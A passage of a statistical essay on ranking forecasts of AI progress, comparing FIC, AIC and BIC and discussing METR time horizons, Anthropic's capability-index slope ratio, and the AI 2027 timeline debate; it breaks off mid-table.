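The tests so far compared forecasts by how close they came to later scores. The rate of AI progress is the slope of a forecast's curve, and a curve that matches past scores well can still estimate the slope badly. No model is best for estimating everything, so a ranking has to depend on which quantity the forecaster wants to estimate.

### Choosing a model for one question

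AIC and BIC pick one model for every purpose. Claeskens and Hjort (2003), in *The focused information criterion*, proposed picking a model for one stated quantity, which they call the focus. For each candidate model, the focused information criterion (FIC) estimates the mean squared error of the focus:

FIC = estimated squared bias + estimated variance

In the terms used earlier for dropping old data, bias is the average miss, variance is the square of the scatter, and the square root of the FIC estimates the typical error. The forecast with the lowest FIC ranks first.

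A model's bias depends on the true value, which is unknown. The focused information criterion (FIC) therefore assumes that a wide model, containing every parameter under consideration, is adequate, and compares each simpler model's estimate with the wide model's. The squared gap between the two estimates overstates the squared bias, because noise creates a gap even when the simpler model is right. The FIC corrects for this by subtracting the variance of the gap, and it sets negative results to zero.

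In *Focused Information Criteria*, Claeskens and Hjort (2026) use the FIC to choose among 32 models of the risk of a serious eye disease in 691 people with diabetes. AIC selects one model for everybody, which adds pulse rate and protein in the urine to the basic model. Among men with a high pulse rate and body-mass index, the FIC selects the same model for those with protein in their urine. For those with neither protein in their urine nor swelling in the eye, it adds only body-mass index. For those with swelling but no protein, it adds only a measure of blood sugar.

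They also show that, in ordinary linear regression with plenty of data, AIC ranks models as FIC would if it were averaged with equal weight over the trend's level at every data point. Applied to a frontier series, AIC therefore gives the trend's level when GPT-4 came out as much weight as its level today, and it doesn't target today's slope.

If the bend in the previous section's invented index of 12 quarterly scores is moved to the halfway point, the average rate so far is 12 points a year and the current rate is 16. A forecaster who knows the date of the bend can fit a single line, a bent line, or a separate line to each half, which also allows a jump between the halves.

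| Curve | Typical error in the average rate so far | Typical error in the rate now |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | 0.50 | 4.03 |
| Bent line | 0.50 | 1.13 |
| Separate lines | 0.56 | 1.43 |

The single line's slope is 12 on average. This matches the average rate, which the single line estimates slightly more accurately than the separate lines do. But it is 4 points below the rate now, which the single line estimates much less accurately. The forecaster can't see these errors, but she can calculate the FIC. If her estimates happen to equal the true values, the single line and the separate lines differ by 4 points for the rate now. The single line's score is then about 14.4, which is the square of that gap (16), minus 1.8 for noise in the gap, plus a variance of 0.25. The bent line scores 1.3 and the separate lines 2.1.

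The single and bent lines tie on the average rate only because the bend is exactly in the middle. If it were anywhere else, one line would be better for both questions. Claeskens and Hjort show that when two models differ by a single parameter, which one is better doesn't depend on the quantity being estimated. The simpler model is better if the extra parameter's true value is smaller than the standard error of its estimate, which here means a speed-up of less than about 2 points a year. Changing the question can therefore reverse the ranking only if the models differ by two or more parameters, such as a change of slope and its date, or a change of slope and a jump.

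The FIC also depends on the wide model being adequate. If the ECI's slope changed because of newer tests, a line with a bend in it will give a good estimate of how fast the index is rising but a misleading estimate of how fast AI is improving.

### Three different rates

"How fast is progress?" can refer to the average rate so far, the rate now, or the average rate over the coming years. The invented series at the start all rose from 100 to 130 in three years, so they have the same average so far:

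| Shape | Average so far | Gain in the last year | Rate now | Average over the next three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Accelerating (quadratic) | 10 | 12 | 13 | 16 |
| Levelling-off | 10 | 11 | about 10 | 4 |
| Change of slope | 10 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Jump | 10 | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| Further jumps at random | 10 | 18 | 6 between jumps | 10 expected |

When a trend is steady, the long-run average, current and future rates are all equal, so a forecaster should use the longest record available. After the slope changes, the long-run average is out of date, but the current rate is a good guide to the future rate, provided the slope doesn't change again.

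A one-off jump raises the average rate of progress over any period that includes it, especially a short one, but doesn't change the rate afterward. In the table, the jump makes the last year's gain 18 points, three times the underlying rate. A forecast that extends that gain will be far too high. A year later, the annual gain will drop back to 6 points, which will look like a slowdown even though the underlying rate hasn't changed.

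The current rate of progress can differ from the average rate over the coming years even without a sudden jump. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* takes the trend since 2024 as the current rate, but predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. It argues that developers can't keep raising that share so quickly. Refitting the past data can't test this argument, because the proposed cause of the slowdown would take effect only after the period those data cover.

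### METR's start dates

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for three start dates, on its old set of 170 tasks and its new set of 228. Brackets show 95% intervals where METR gives them, and the last column converts the doubling times from the new set into growth per year.

| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks | Growth a year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
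| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Over two years, the slowest of the new rates would multiply the horizon by 13 and the fastest by about 300, but METR gives no uncertainty interval for the fastest. The new set has results for only 14 models, 11 of which set a record, and the fit since 2024 uses only some of those.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the choice of tasks. The new tasks lowered the horizon of GPT-4's November 2023 version from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and raised that of Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 minutes to 320. Based on these two models alone, the horizon doubled every 147 days on the old tasks and every 116 days on the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times, and the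 rest have estimated times.

Picking a start date also adds a breakpoint. A line fitted to AI models released since January 2024 is the later half of a fit with two separate lines that break at that date. The line METR quotes has two parameters, but the whole fit has five: two levels, two slopes and the date. With 12 record scores, BIC would add 7.5 points for the three extra parameters. A doubling time "since 2024" carries no such penalty because it leaves out the line for the earlier models.

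A forecaster might try several start dates and report only the fastest result. Suppose the invented index had followed a steady trend with the same noise. A forecaster who fits lines to all 12 scores, the last eight and the last five, then keeps the steepest, will overstate the rate by about 0.85 points a year on average, or 7% of a trend of 12 points a year. METR's since-2024 rate is more than twice its full-series rate, so the choice of window probably doesn't explain the whole difference. METR also published all three figures, which lets readers see how much the start date matters.

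The natural estimate of the average doubling time since 2019 is 196 days. A fit that starts later gives a noisier estimate of the current rate, but a less biased one if growth sped up in 2024. Epoch's fit to METR's data suggests that the change came in October 2024. If so, even the since-2024 window includes several months of the slower trend. The best estimate of the current doubling time is therefore probably closer to 89 days than to 196, with wide uncertainty on both sides.

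Newer results don't settle the ranking. By mid-August 2026, METR had added several models to its tracker but no new doubling time. Faisal's second-hand figure of one doubling every 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year, falls between the since-2023 and since-2024 estimates. The newest models alone give too uncertain a rate to help. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, and METR's best estimates for the two imply a doubling every 56 days. The doubling time would be about 20 months at the lower end of Opus 4.6's interval and 19 days at the upper end.

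### Catching a speed-up early

A government or company that wants early warning of an acceleration can't wait years for a long series of data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, used simulated data to test how soon an acceleration could be detected.

Ho and colleagues simulated AI models whose capability rose along a straight line until a set date, such as the start of 2027, and at least twice as fast afterwards. The difficulty of the benchmarks kept rising at the old rate. One setup had 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks, with each model tested on a random quarter of them. Ho and colleagues then estimated the models' capabilities from the noisy scores alone and fitted a bent line to the frontier. The program searched for the date of the bend and flagged an acceleration if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one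 exceeded a chosen threshold.

With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months when every model sped up. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, an eightfold speed-up took about as long to detect as a twofold one.

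When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, the program raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Many of its quick detections may therefore have been noise that happened to cross the threshold at the right time.

Even if the method caught every real acceleration, a 38% false-alarm rate means that an alarm would multiply the odds of a real acceleration by at most 2.6. That would raise a 10% probability to 23%. Ho and colleagues accordingly recommend the method for flagging possible accelerations that need further investigation. In its summary for general readers, Epoch AI gives the delay of two to three months but not the false-alarm rate, though it notes that a real acceleration might be more gradual than a single bend.

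Real scores may be harder to interpret than the simulated ones. If the ECI's growth rate since 2024 doubled again, scores would rise by about 4 extra points in three months, which is less than the 6.5-point width of the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5.

On real data, Ho and colleagues found a bend in April 2024, with the later slope 1.95 times the earlier one. This was just below their threshold of 2, so the program wouldn't have raised an alarm. Adding the sparse scores from before 2023 gave a ratio of about 1.7 and moved the bend to the middle of the year. A yes-or-no alarm discards information, because it treats ratios of 1.95 and 2.05 differently even though they are practically the same evidence.

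### Anthropic's slope ratio

In April 2026, Anthropic used a version of this method in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. It calculated its own capability index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It then kept only the Claude models that set a company record, fitted a two-piece line, and divided the later slope by the earlier one.

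Anthropic doesn't search for the breakpoint. It repeats the calculation with the break at each of the three preceding models and reports a range of 1.86 to 4.3. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, lists the slopes behind that range, in index points a year:

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope | Later slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
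| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier slope barely depends on the breakpoint, but the later slope more than doubles when the break moves to Opus 4.6, because it then rests on only two months and one newer model, Mythos Preview. If the line stays fixed at the break, a 3-point error in Mythos Preview's score changes the later slope by 18 points a year and the ratio of the slopes by more than 1. With the break at Opus 4.5, the same error changes the ratio by about 0.5 at most. The ratio of 4.28 is better evidence of a big step between two models than of a growth rate worth extrapolating.

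Such an error is quite possible. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview is more capable than most of its benchmarks can measure well, and that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could change its score. The company found that the ratio stayed relatively stable when it removed groups of benchmarks or models. It also refitted the index at each past release, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break when it comes out. This is a good test for false alarms, but the card doesn't include a false-alarm rate.

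The slope ratio also doesn't distinguish a jump from a change of slope, because a jump near the end of a series makes the later line steeper. A commenter on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article about Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic's figures for the next model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic extended the pre-Mythos trend of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above this line, or about five months ahead, while Opus 4.7 was only 1 point above it. The commenter concludes that Mythos Preview probably hadn't accelerated Anthropic's research enough to improve Opus 4.7. The slope ratio excludes Opus 4.7 because that model didn't set a record.

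(The old slope fell from 15.7 to 13.6 between the two cards, perhaps because of a scaling mistake. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports that Anthropic had first fixed the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. Correcting this multiplies every slope by the same factor, so it doesn't affect their ratio.)

In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 scored modestly higher than Mythos Preview on the index and was about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview had been. It concluded that capability was improving at a roughly constant rate and not accelerating further. This pattern fits a jump in April followed by growth at the old rate. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1 and became the first Opus model to reach the higher Mythos line, according to the blog post *Claude Opus 5*, so the higher level was no longer limited to the Mythos models.

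But a few months is too short a time to rule out a change of slope. If the index kept growing at 13.6 points a year after Mythos Preview, it would gain 2.3 points in two months, and at double that rate it would gain 4.5. That difference is well within the uncertainty of a single score, although after a year it would be nearly 14 points. METR's 1.9-fold estimate, which outsiders can't easily check, is evidence for a lasting change of slope. The forecast rate for the coming year depends more on the choice between a jump and a change of slope than on whether Anthropic's ratio was 1.86 or 4.3.

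### Faster progress and AI-driven research

Anthropic tracks the slope of an AI capability index because its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" caused by AI doing AI research. Anthropic interprets this as a doubling of the pace of progress. A steeper slope can't show that AI caused the acceleration, since new ideas from people or more computing power would have the same effect. Whether the curve bends can also depend on the choice of axis.

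Anthropic gives several reasons for not attributing the Mythos Preview bend to AI. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, who said the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. This is its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least support in public, because the advances are secret. Staff also credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions in the first weeks of internal use. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than staff had first thought, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

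An index can also miss the start of an AI-driven acceleration, even if it measures existing models precisely. A model's score reflects the work that went into building it, and any AI help with that work came from earlier models. Mythos Preview's own effect on research would therefore appear only in the scores of its successors.

Anthropic also surveyed its technical staff, who estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company calculates that this speeds up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because research also needs computing power for experiments, and that doubling the rate of progress would require a productivity gain about ten times larger. If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' output, the fourfold gain would speed it up by only about 30%. That is much less than the smallest slope ratio, 1.86, so if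 Anthropic's estimates are right, something other than AI assistance must account for most of the bend.

The productivity figure is a weak basis for that calculation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines Anthropic's February report on earlier models, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also argues that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. So although Anthropic's examples of mistakes a competent researcher wouldn't make show that its models can't yet replace its researchers, they don't rule out a large speed-up.

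Anthropic has kept to its conclusion since then. Its June card cites unpublished internal measures that show no sustained doubling due to AI, and in July it judged that Claude Opus 5 doesn't cross the threshold either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development, and that this requires evidence from inside AI companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also says the existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast automated AI research, and notes that almost all of this evidence comes from patchy, voluntary company disclosures.

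The cause matters most for the average rate over the coming years. If a human discovery produced a single jump at Mythos Preview, the old slope is the better forecast until there is evidence of another discovery. If AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, even the new slope may be too low.

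## Ranking forecasts of when a threshold is reached

The date when a threshold is reached depends on the whole path of progress up to it, not just the current rate. The distance to the threshold affects which differences between forecasts matter most.

### What moves the date

A steady trend, y = a + bt, reaches a threshold c at

t = (c − a)/b

If today's level is a and capability grows by 10 points a year, it will reach a threshold of a + 30 in three years. It will get there sooner after a jump, because fewer points remain, or with a steeper slope, because each point takes less time. The table compares a jump of 10 points today with a lasting increase in the slope from 10 to 15 points a year.

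| Distance to the threshold | Steady trend | After the jump | With the steeper slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 1.5 years | 0.5 years | 1 year |
| 30 points | 3 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 60 points | 6 years | 5 years | 4 years |
| 120 points | 12 years | 11 years | 8 years |

The jump shortens the wait by its size divided by the slope, which is one year however far away the threshold is. The steeper slope shortens the wait by a third, so it matters more than the jump when the threshold is more than 30 points away. A forecaster should therefore mainly check whether capability has just jumped when the threshold is near, and put more effort into estimating the slope when it is distant.

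Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the company's old trend. If that lead came from a one-off jump, every later threshold also comes about five months sooner. If the slope instead doubled from 13.6 points a year, the lead keeps growing, and a level 40 points higher would arrive in about a year and a half instead of three years.

The focused information criterion can target a threshold date, but only if the wide model still holds when the threshold is reached, which past scores can't establish.

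### The same average rate with different dates

Suppose one forecaster expects steady growth of 10 points a year. Another expects jumps of 10 points at random times, once a year on average, with no growth in between. Both expect an average of 10 points a year, so ranking the forecasts by average rate produces a tie.

Reaching a threshold 5 points away takes one jump, and the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−t). Reaching a threshold 30 points away takes three jumps, and the chance of at least three in t years is 1 − e^(−t)(1 + t + t²/2).

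| Threshold | Deadline | Steady growth | Random jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points away | 3 months | 0% | 22% |
| 5 points away | 6 months | 100% | 39% |
| 5 points away | 1 year | 100% | 63% |
| 30 points away | 18 months | 0% | 19% |
| 30 points away | 3 years | 100% | 58% |
| 30 points away | 5 years | 100% | 88% |

If AI capability grows in random jumps, it could cross a threshold early and is fairly likely to cross it late. If a safeguard takes 18 months to build and must be ready before AI gains 30 points, the steady forecast implies no risk that the safeguard will be late, while the random-jump forecast implies a risk of almost one in five.

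The average wait for a 30-point gain is three years in both forecasts. For a 5-point gain, it is one year with jumps and six months without, because capability doesn't rise until the first jump, which overshoots the threshold. Over longer distances, the random timing of the jumps averages out. A threshold 100 points away takes ten jumps to reach, and the chance of crossing it in half the expected time is only 3%.

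### Four curves through METR's results

These examples assume that the forecaster knows which process is at work. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tested whether METR's task results can show which one it is. METR first estimates each AI model's time horizon and then fits a line to the horizons. The reanalysis estimates everything together, using a formula from educational testing that has the same form as the ECI's. Each AI model has an ability, and each task has a difficulty and a slope. Kwa and colleagues explain that in METR's formula, a task's difficulty is the logarithm of the time it takes a human, and each AI model, rather than each task, has a slope. The reanalysis models difficulty as rising with the logarithm of human time, plus a random part, because tasks of the same length aren't equally hard.

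Ability then follows one of four curves over the models' release dates. If the curve is a straight line, the time horizon grows exponentially. The table gives the average predicted dates for reaching 50% horizons of one month and 125 years, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Curve for ability | Parameters | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
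| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Levelling-off | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic reach the first threshold 10 months apart and the second 31 months apart, yet all four curves fit METR's results about equally well. The post also fits a curve on which ability becomes infinite at some date, but fitting it to the data hardly changed the date its author had assumed beforehand.

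The post compared the curves by estimating how well each predicts a result left out of the fit. It took the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the omitted result, and added up these logarithms over all results. (Statisticians call the total the leave-one-out expected log predictive density, and usually approximate it to avoid thousands of refits.) The totals differed by about 6 at most, and the post considers the gaps too small to rank the curves. A gap of 6 corresponds to a 400-fold difference in probability, but the totals have sampling errors.

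This score is also a weak test of a long-range forecast. When one result is left out, the other results from the same AI model stay in the data and already show a lot about how capable that model is, so the prediction depends little on the curve through the release dates. Leaving out every model released after a certain date, as Epoch did when it compared eight curves, would test the shapes more directly.

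A METR researcher replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that most of the curves probably wouldn't fit the older models. The researcher guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period. The post's author then added the older results, and the gap between the curves shrank to about 3. The older models also introduced a kink that no single smooth curve fit well. A line with a bend was therefore a strong candidate, but the author didn't try one because the fits took too long to run.

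The intervals in the table are also too narrow, because the reanalysis treats the time humans take on each task as exactly known. METR usually has few or no successful human attempts at a task.

### Changing the success rate

In the replies, people also disputed what an 80% time horizon means. It could be the task length at which an AI model has an 80% chance of completing a task of typical difficulty for that length, or a randomly chosen task of that length. The second horizon is shorter because very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than very easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon in the reanalysis is 21 minutes under the first definition and 0.8 minutes under the second.

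On the straight line, switching to the stricter definition moves the one-month date from February 2029 to October 2030, and the 125-year date from December 2032 to August 2034. Both delays are 20 months and can be calculated in the same way as the effect of a jump. The stricter definition cuts the horizon 26-fold, or by 4.7 doublings, which take 20 months to regain at the reanalysis's doubling time of 4.3 months. On the quadratic, the delay is only 10 or 11 months because later doublings come faster.

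The post had claimed that METR's published horizons used the first definition and were therefore about ten times too long. METR's staff disagreed. METR fits its curve to hard and easy tasks of each length together, so it already allows for much of the variation. For the newest model at the time, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, compared with roughly 110 and 5 minutes on the reanalysis's two definitions. The post's author accepted that it had misdescribed METR's method.

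A statistician who works with METR built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, rather than ten times shorter. The statistician suspected that the reanalysis mistook errors in estimated human times for real differences in difficulty. That seems a likely cause, since METR has no measured human time for most of its longest tasks. But even the full 26-fold difference would move the date when the straight line reaches 125 years less than the choice between a line and a quadratic does.

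### The AI 2027 curve

AI 2027 is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. To support it, its forecasters estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. One of their two methods extended the trend in METR's 80% time horizon. According to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, this method gave a 45% probability to an accelerating curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

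The forecasters published this rule without an equation. The physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked one out. If the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

T₀ + T₀(1 − α) + T₀(1 − α)² + … = T₀(1 − (1 − α)ⁿ)/α

Writing n as log₂(H/H₀), where H₀ is the starting horizon, and solving for the horizon H at time t gives

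H = H₀(1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

The forecasters' central values were a starting horizon of 15 minutes, a first doubling time (T₀) of 4.5 months and an α of 0.1. With these values, the exponent is about −6.6 and the horizon becomes infinite at T₀/α, or 45 months after the start.

The forecasters Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic disagreed about the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose 10 years and Jurkovic chose a month and a half. The table shows how many months it would take to reach each threshold, counting 167 working hours as a month and ignoring any speed-up from AI doing AI research.

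| Threshold | Doublings needed | Exponential | Accelerating curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 125 years | 19.9 | 90 months | 39 months |
| Infinite | – | never | 45 months |

The two forecasters' thresholds differ by a factor of 80, which shifts the date by 28 months on the exponential but only 8 on the accelerating curve. The smaller shift helps when nobody knows the right threshold, but the accelerating curve's date depends heavily on T₀ and α instead. With an α of 0.05 the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months, and with 0.15 after 30. The original forecast fixed α at 0.1 in every simulation of this curve.

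### Which objections were about simplicity

One of titotal's objections was that the form of the curve is arbitrary, since infinitely many curves grow faster than an exponential. To demonstrate this, titotal fitted two of them to METR's data, the AI 2027 formula (with α now estimated at 8.4%) and a quadratic on the logarithmic scale. Each has three parameters, and they fit almost equally well. The AI 2027 formula predicts an infinite horizon by 2030, while the quadratic predicts a horizon of a few months.

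Another objection was that the curve with the forecasters' own central values didn't match METR's past data once it included the expected speed-up of AI research. titotal also found it absurd that the starting horizon hardly matters. With the same T₀ and α, a curve starting at 15 nanoseconds would reach a horizon of a month and a half only about 15 months later than one starting at 15 minutes. With an exponential, the delay would be 13 years.

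titotal separately objected to the model's complexity, noting that the full model has at least nine parameters while METR had 11 data points. But the accelerating curve has only one more parameter than the exponential, and a moderate improvement in fit could outweigh the penalty for it. The forecasters also set most of the other parameters by judgment instead of fitting them to METR's data, so those parameters can't overfit the data in the usual sense. The data don't support them either, so they need other evidence, and titotal's more important complaint was that most of them had little.

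titotal drew six curves, without endorsing any, to show how many stories someone could tell about the same data:

| Story | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating, each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with faster research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Quadratic on the logarithmic scale | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
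| Exponential at the long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 10 hours | never | never |

The longest task length reported for AI models by late 2026 was about a working week, though this figure is secondhand. The first two curves therefore rose too fast. The other four are harder to rule out, and their forecast dates still differ by years.

### The forecasters' reply

The AI Futures Project's main argument for acceleration was conceptual. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition. If developers can build one with finite computing power and better algorithms, time horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

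titotal rejected the idea of an infinite horizon, because taken literally it would mean a task that a person could finish only with infinite time. The forecasters' original write-up had a doubt of its own. METR's horizon requires a fixed success rate, and success could keep falling as tasks get longer even for an AI that outperforms people. They still accept that this could happen, but now think it more likely that a superintelligent AI's success rate would rise with task length, or level off somewhere above 80%. Even if they are right, the argument doesn't say when the acceleration begins. Growth could stay nearly exponential past a horizon of a month and a half, or even 10 years, and then accelerate, so the argument supports an early date for a superhuman coder only weakly.

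Their second argument, which does concern timing, is that long tasks depend heavily on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, and these carry over from one long task to another. Going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should therefore be easier than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks. titotal thought the opposite might hold for language models, because they learn from examples and people have written far more tutorials for short jobs than for year-long ones.

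Lifland tested his intuitions by estimating how hard various increases in time horizon would be before calculating what those estimates implied. His estimates for going from one to four hours and from one to four weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7% less effort than the last. His estimates for going from one to four weeks and from one to four years implied 30%. By these estimates, the original 10% was too high at short horizons and too low at long ones. He calls this weak evidence but thinks little better evidence is available.

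He also defended the formula as simple. The forecasters tried other curves that might match his intuitions better but found none that was "comparably simple". Their rule is easy to state, so it does well on description length, while titotal had criticized the full model for its number of parameters. Both sides could therefore claim simplicity. But titotal's quadratic is as easy to state as the AI 2027 formula and has the same number of parameters, so the two tie on both measures.

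The forecasters had a good answer to the objection about the starting horizon. They replied that anyone who lowers it should also lengthen the first doubling time, because they think the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, not on the calendar date. An AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would then take about 16 years to double it and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

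The poor match to past data came largely from a bug. After the forecasters fixed it, the accelerating curve matched METR's history much better and the exponential curve matched it worse. They admit this was luck, since they hadn't checked the fit to past data before publishing. They had also argued that shrinking delays between training and release were evidence of acceleration. titotal pointed out that shrinking delays would only make underlying progress look faster than it was, and the forecasters withdrew the argument.

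### Why METR kept the exponential

METR preferred an exponential to a hyperbola and to a straight line fitted to the unlogged values of the horizon. In the current version of its paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the exponential explains at least 96% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon. A double exponential includes the ordinary exponential as a special case but allows the growth rate itself to grow. METR declined to fit one because, with only 12 frontier models, it thought that extra parameters would be more likely to cause overfitting than to improve predictions.

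METR's comparison doesn't settle the AI 2027 dispute. An ordinary hyperbola, with a horizon proportional to 1/(T − t), is the AI 2027 formula with an α of 0.5, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. An exponential is the limit as α approaches zero. The hyperbola's poor fit is evidence against that extreme acceleration, but it is much weaker evidence about an α of 0.08 or 0.1.

The high share of variance explained is weaker evidence than it looks, because a straight line can fit a gently accelerating series almost perfectly. For example, the best straight line through the first four values of the invented quadratic series explains 99% of their variance and is within 1 point of each. But the line reaches 200 in year 10.1, while the quadratic reaches it in year 7.1.

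METR's updated forecast for a one-month horizon is mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. If the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continues, the date could be as early as the start of 2027, but METR has little confidence in that trend because it rests on seven frontier models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* states that its interval excludes most of METR's uncertainty, which comes from possible changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work. An exponential summarizes the 12 models reasonably well, but the narrow interval holds only if the exponential continues.

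### How much the shape mattered

The AI Futures Project later corrected the bug and other problems that titotal and a second critic had found. With Lifland's parameters, the median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The bug that titotal found accounts for nine months of the change in the median.

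The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) allows the effect of the curve's shape to be compared with the effect of everything else. With every parameter at its median, the original method gives January 2027 for the accelerating curve and September 2028 for the exponential, a difference of 20 months. The new model also uses an accelerating curve but gives December 2031, almost five years later than the original method's date for that curve. About two years of that delay come from a smaller estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can fully automate coding. Updated parameters, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the computing power that experiments need each add about a year.

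Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, also ran the new model with an exponential. This moved his date for an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff five years later, to 2034. With the recent doubling time of about four months instead of the slower long-run one, the exponential gave 2030. Accepting a recent change of slope therefore offset four of the five years of delay caused by dropping the accelerating curve.

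By 2026 the group preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because the forecast date depended so heavily on the shape of the time-horizon trend.

### Averaging over shapes

A forecaster doesn't have to choose one shape. AI 2027 itself mixed an accelerating curve, an exponential and, with a weight of 10%, slower growth. To average over shapes, the forecaster gives each one a probability and adds up the weighted chances:

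P(threshold reached by date t) = w₁P₁(t) + w₂P₂(t) + …

The weights can come from marginal likelihoods combined with prior probabilities, or more roughly from AIC or BIC. The choice of penalty therefore affects the forecast. Epoch's April 2024 bend was favored by 13.5 to 1 under AIC and 5.7 to 1 under BIC, but disfavored by 2.9 to 1 under the harshest penalty for its date. If the bend and the single line are the only candidates, the bend's weight is 93%, 85% or 26%, respectively. If some distant threshold were four years away on the bent line and six on the single one, the chance of reaching it within five years would equal the bend's weight.

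Averaging the forecast dates gives a different result from averaging the curves. Suppose the slope is equally likely to be 5 or 15 points a year and the threshold is 30 points away. The average curve rises 10 points a year and crosses the threshold after three years, but the two possible curves cross after six years and two years, which average four. Lowering the slope by a given amount delays the date more than raising it by the same amount advances it, so uncertainty about the slope makes the average date later.

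The average can also be a date that hardly anyone expects. In the reanalysis of METR's data, the straight line reaches a horizon of 125 years in July 2032, and the quadratic reaches it in December 2029. With equal weights, the average is spring 2031, which is before the straight line's 95% interval begins and more than a year after the quadratic's best estimate. If the forecaster gives any weight to a curve that never reaches the threshold, the average is infinite, although the median can still be finite. It is better to report the chance of reaching the threshold by each of several dates.

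Averaging still requires the forecaster to choose which shapes to include. Giving equal weight to the straight line, the quadratic and the power law puts two thirds of the probability on acceleration, just because two of the three are similar accelerating curves. A mixture of smooth curves also leaves out future jumps, whatever the weights. A forecaster who thinks jumps are likely has to add random jumps as another candidate, and past data on a single series provide little guidance on how much weight to give it.

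### How to score the forecasts

Once the threshold has passed, the best forecaster depends on the question they had to answer. Suppose the threshold is 30 points away and three forecasters expect different things:

- Ana expects steady growth of 10 points a year.
- Ben expects steady growth of 6 points a year.
- Cleo expects growth of 6 points a year plus random jumps of 20 points, one every five years on average. Her average rate is also 10 points a year.

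Capability actually rises by 6 points a year, and a 20-point jump after 2.4 years takes it over the threshold. The table shows the forecasters' scores on the crossing date, on the chance they gave of a crossing within 2.5 years, and on their average forecast for the level at year 2, when the true level is 12.

| Forecaster | Median date | Error in the date | Chance within 2.5 years | Squared error | Level at year 2 | Error in the level |
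|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | year 3 | 0.6 years | 0% | 1 | 20 | 8 |
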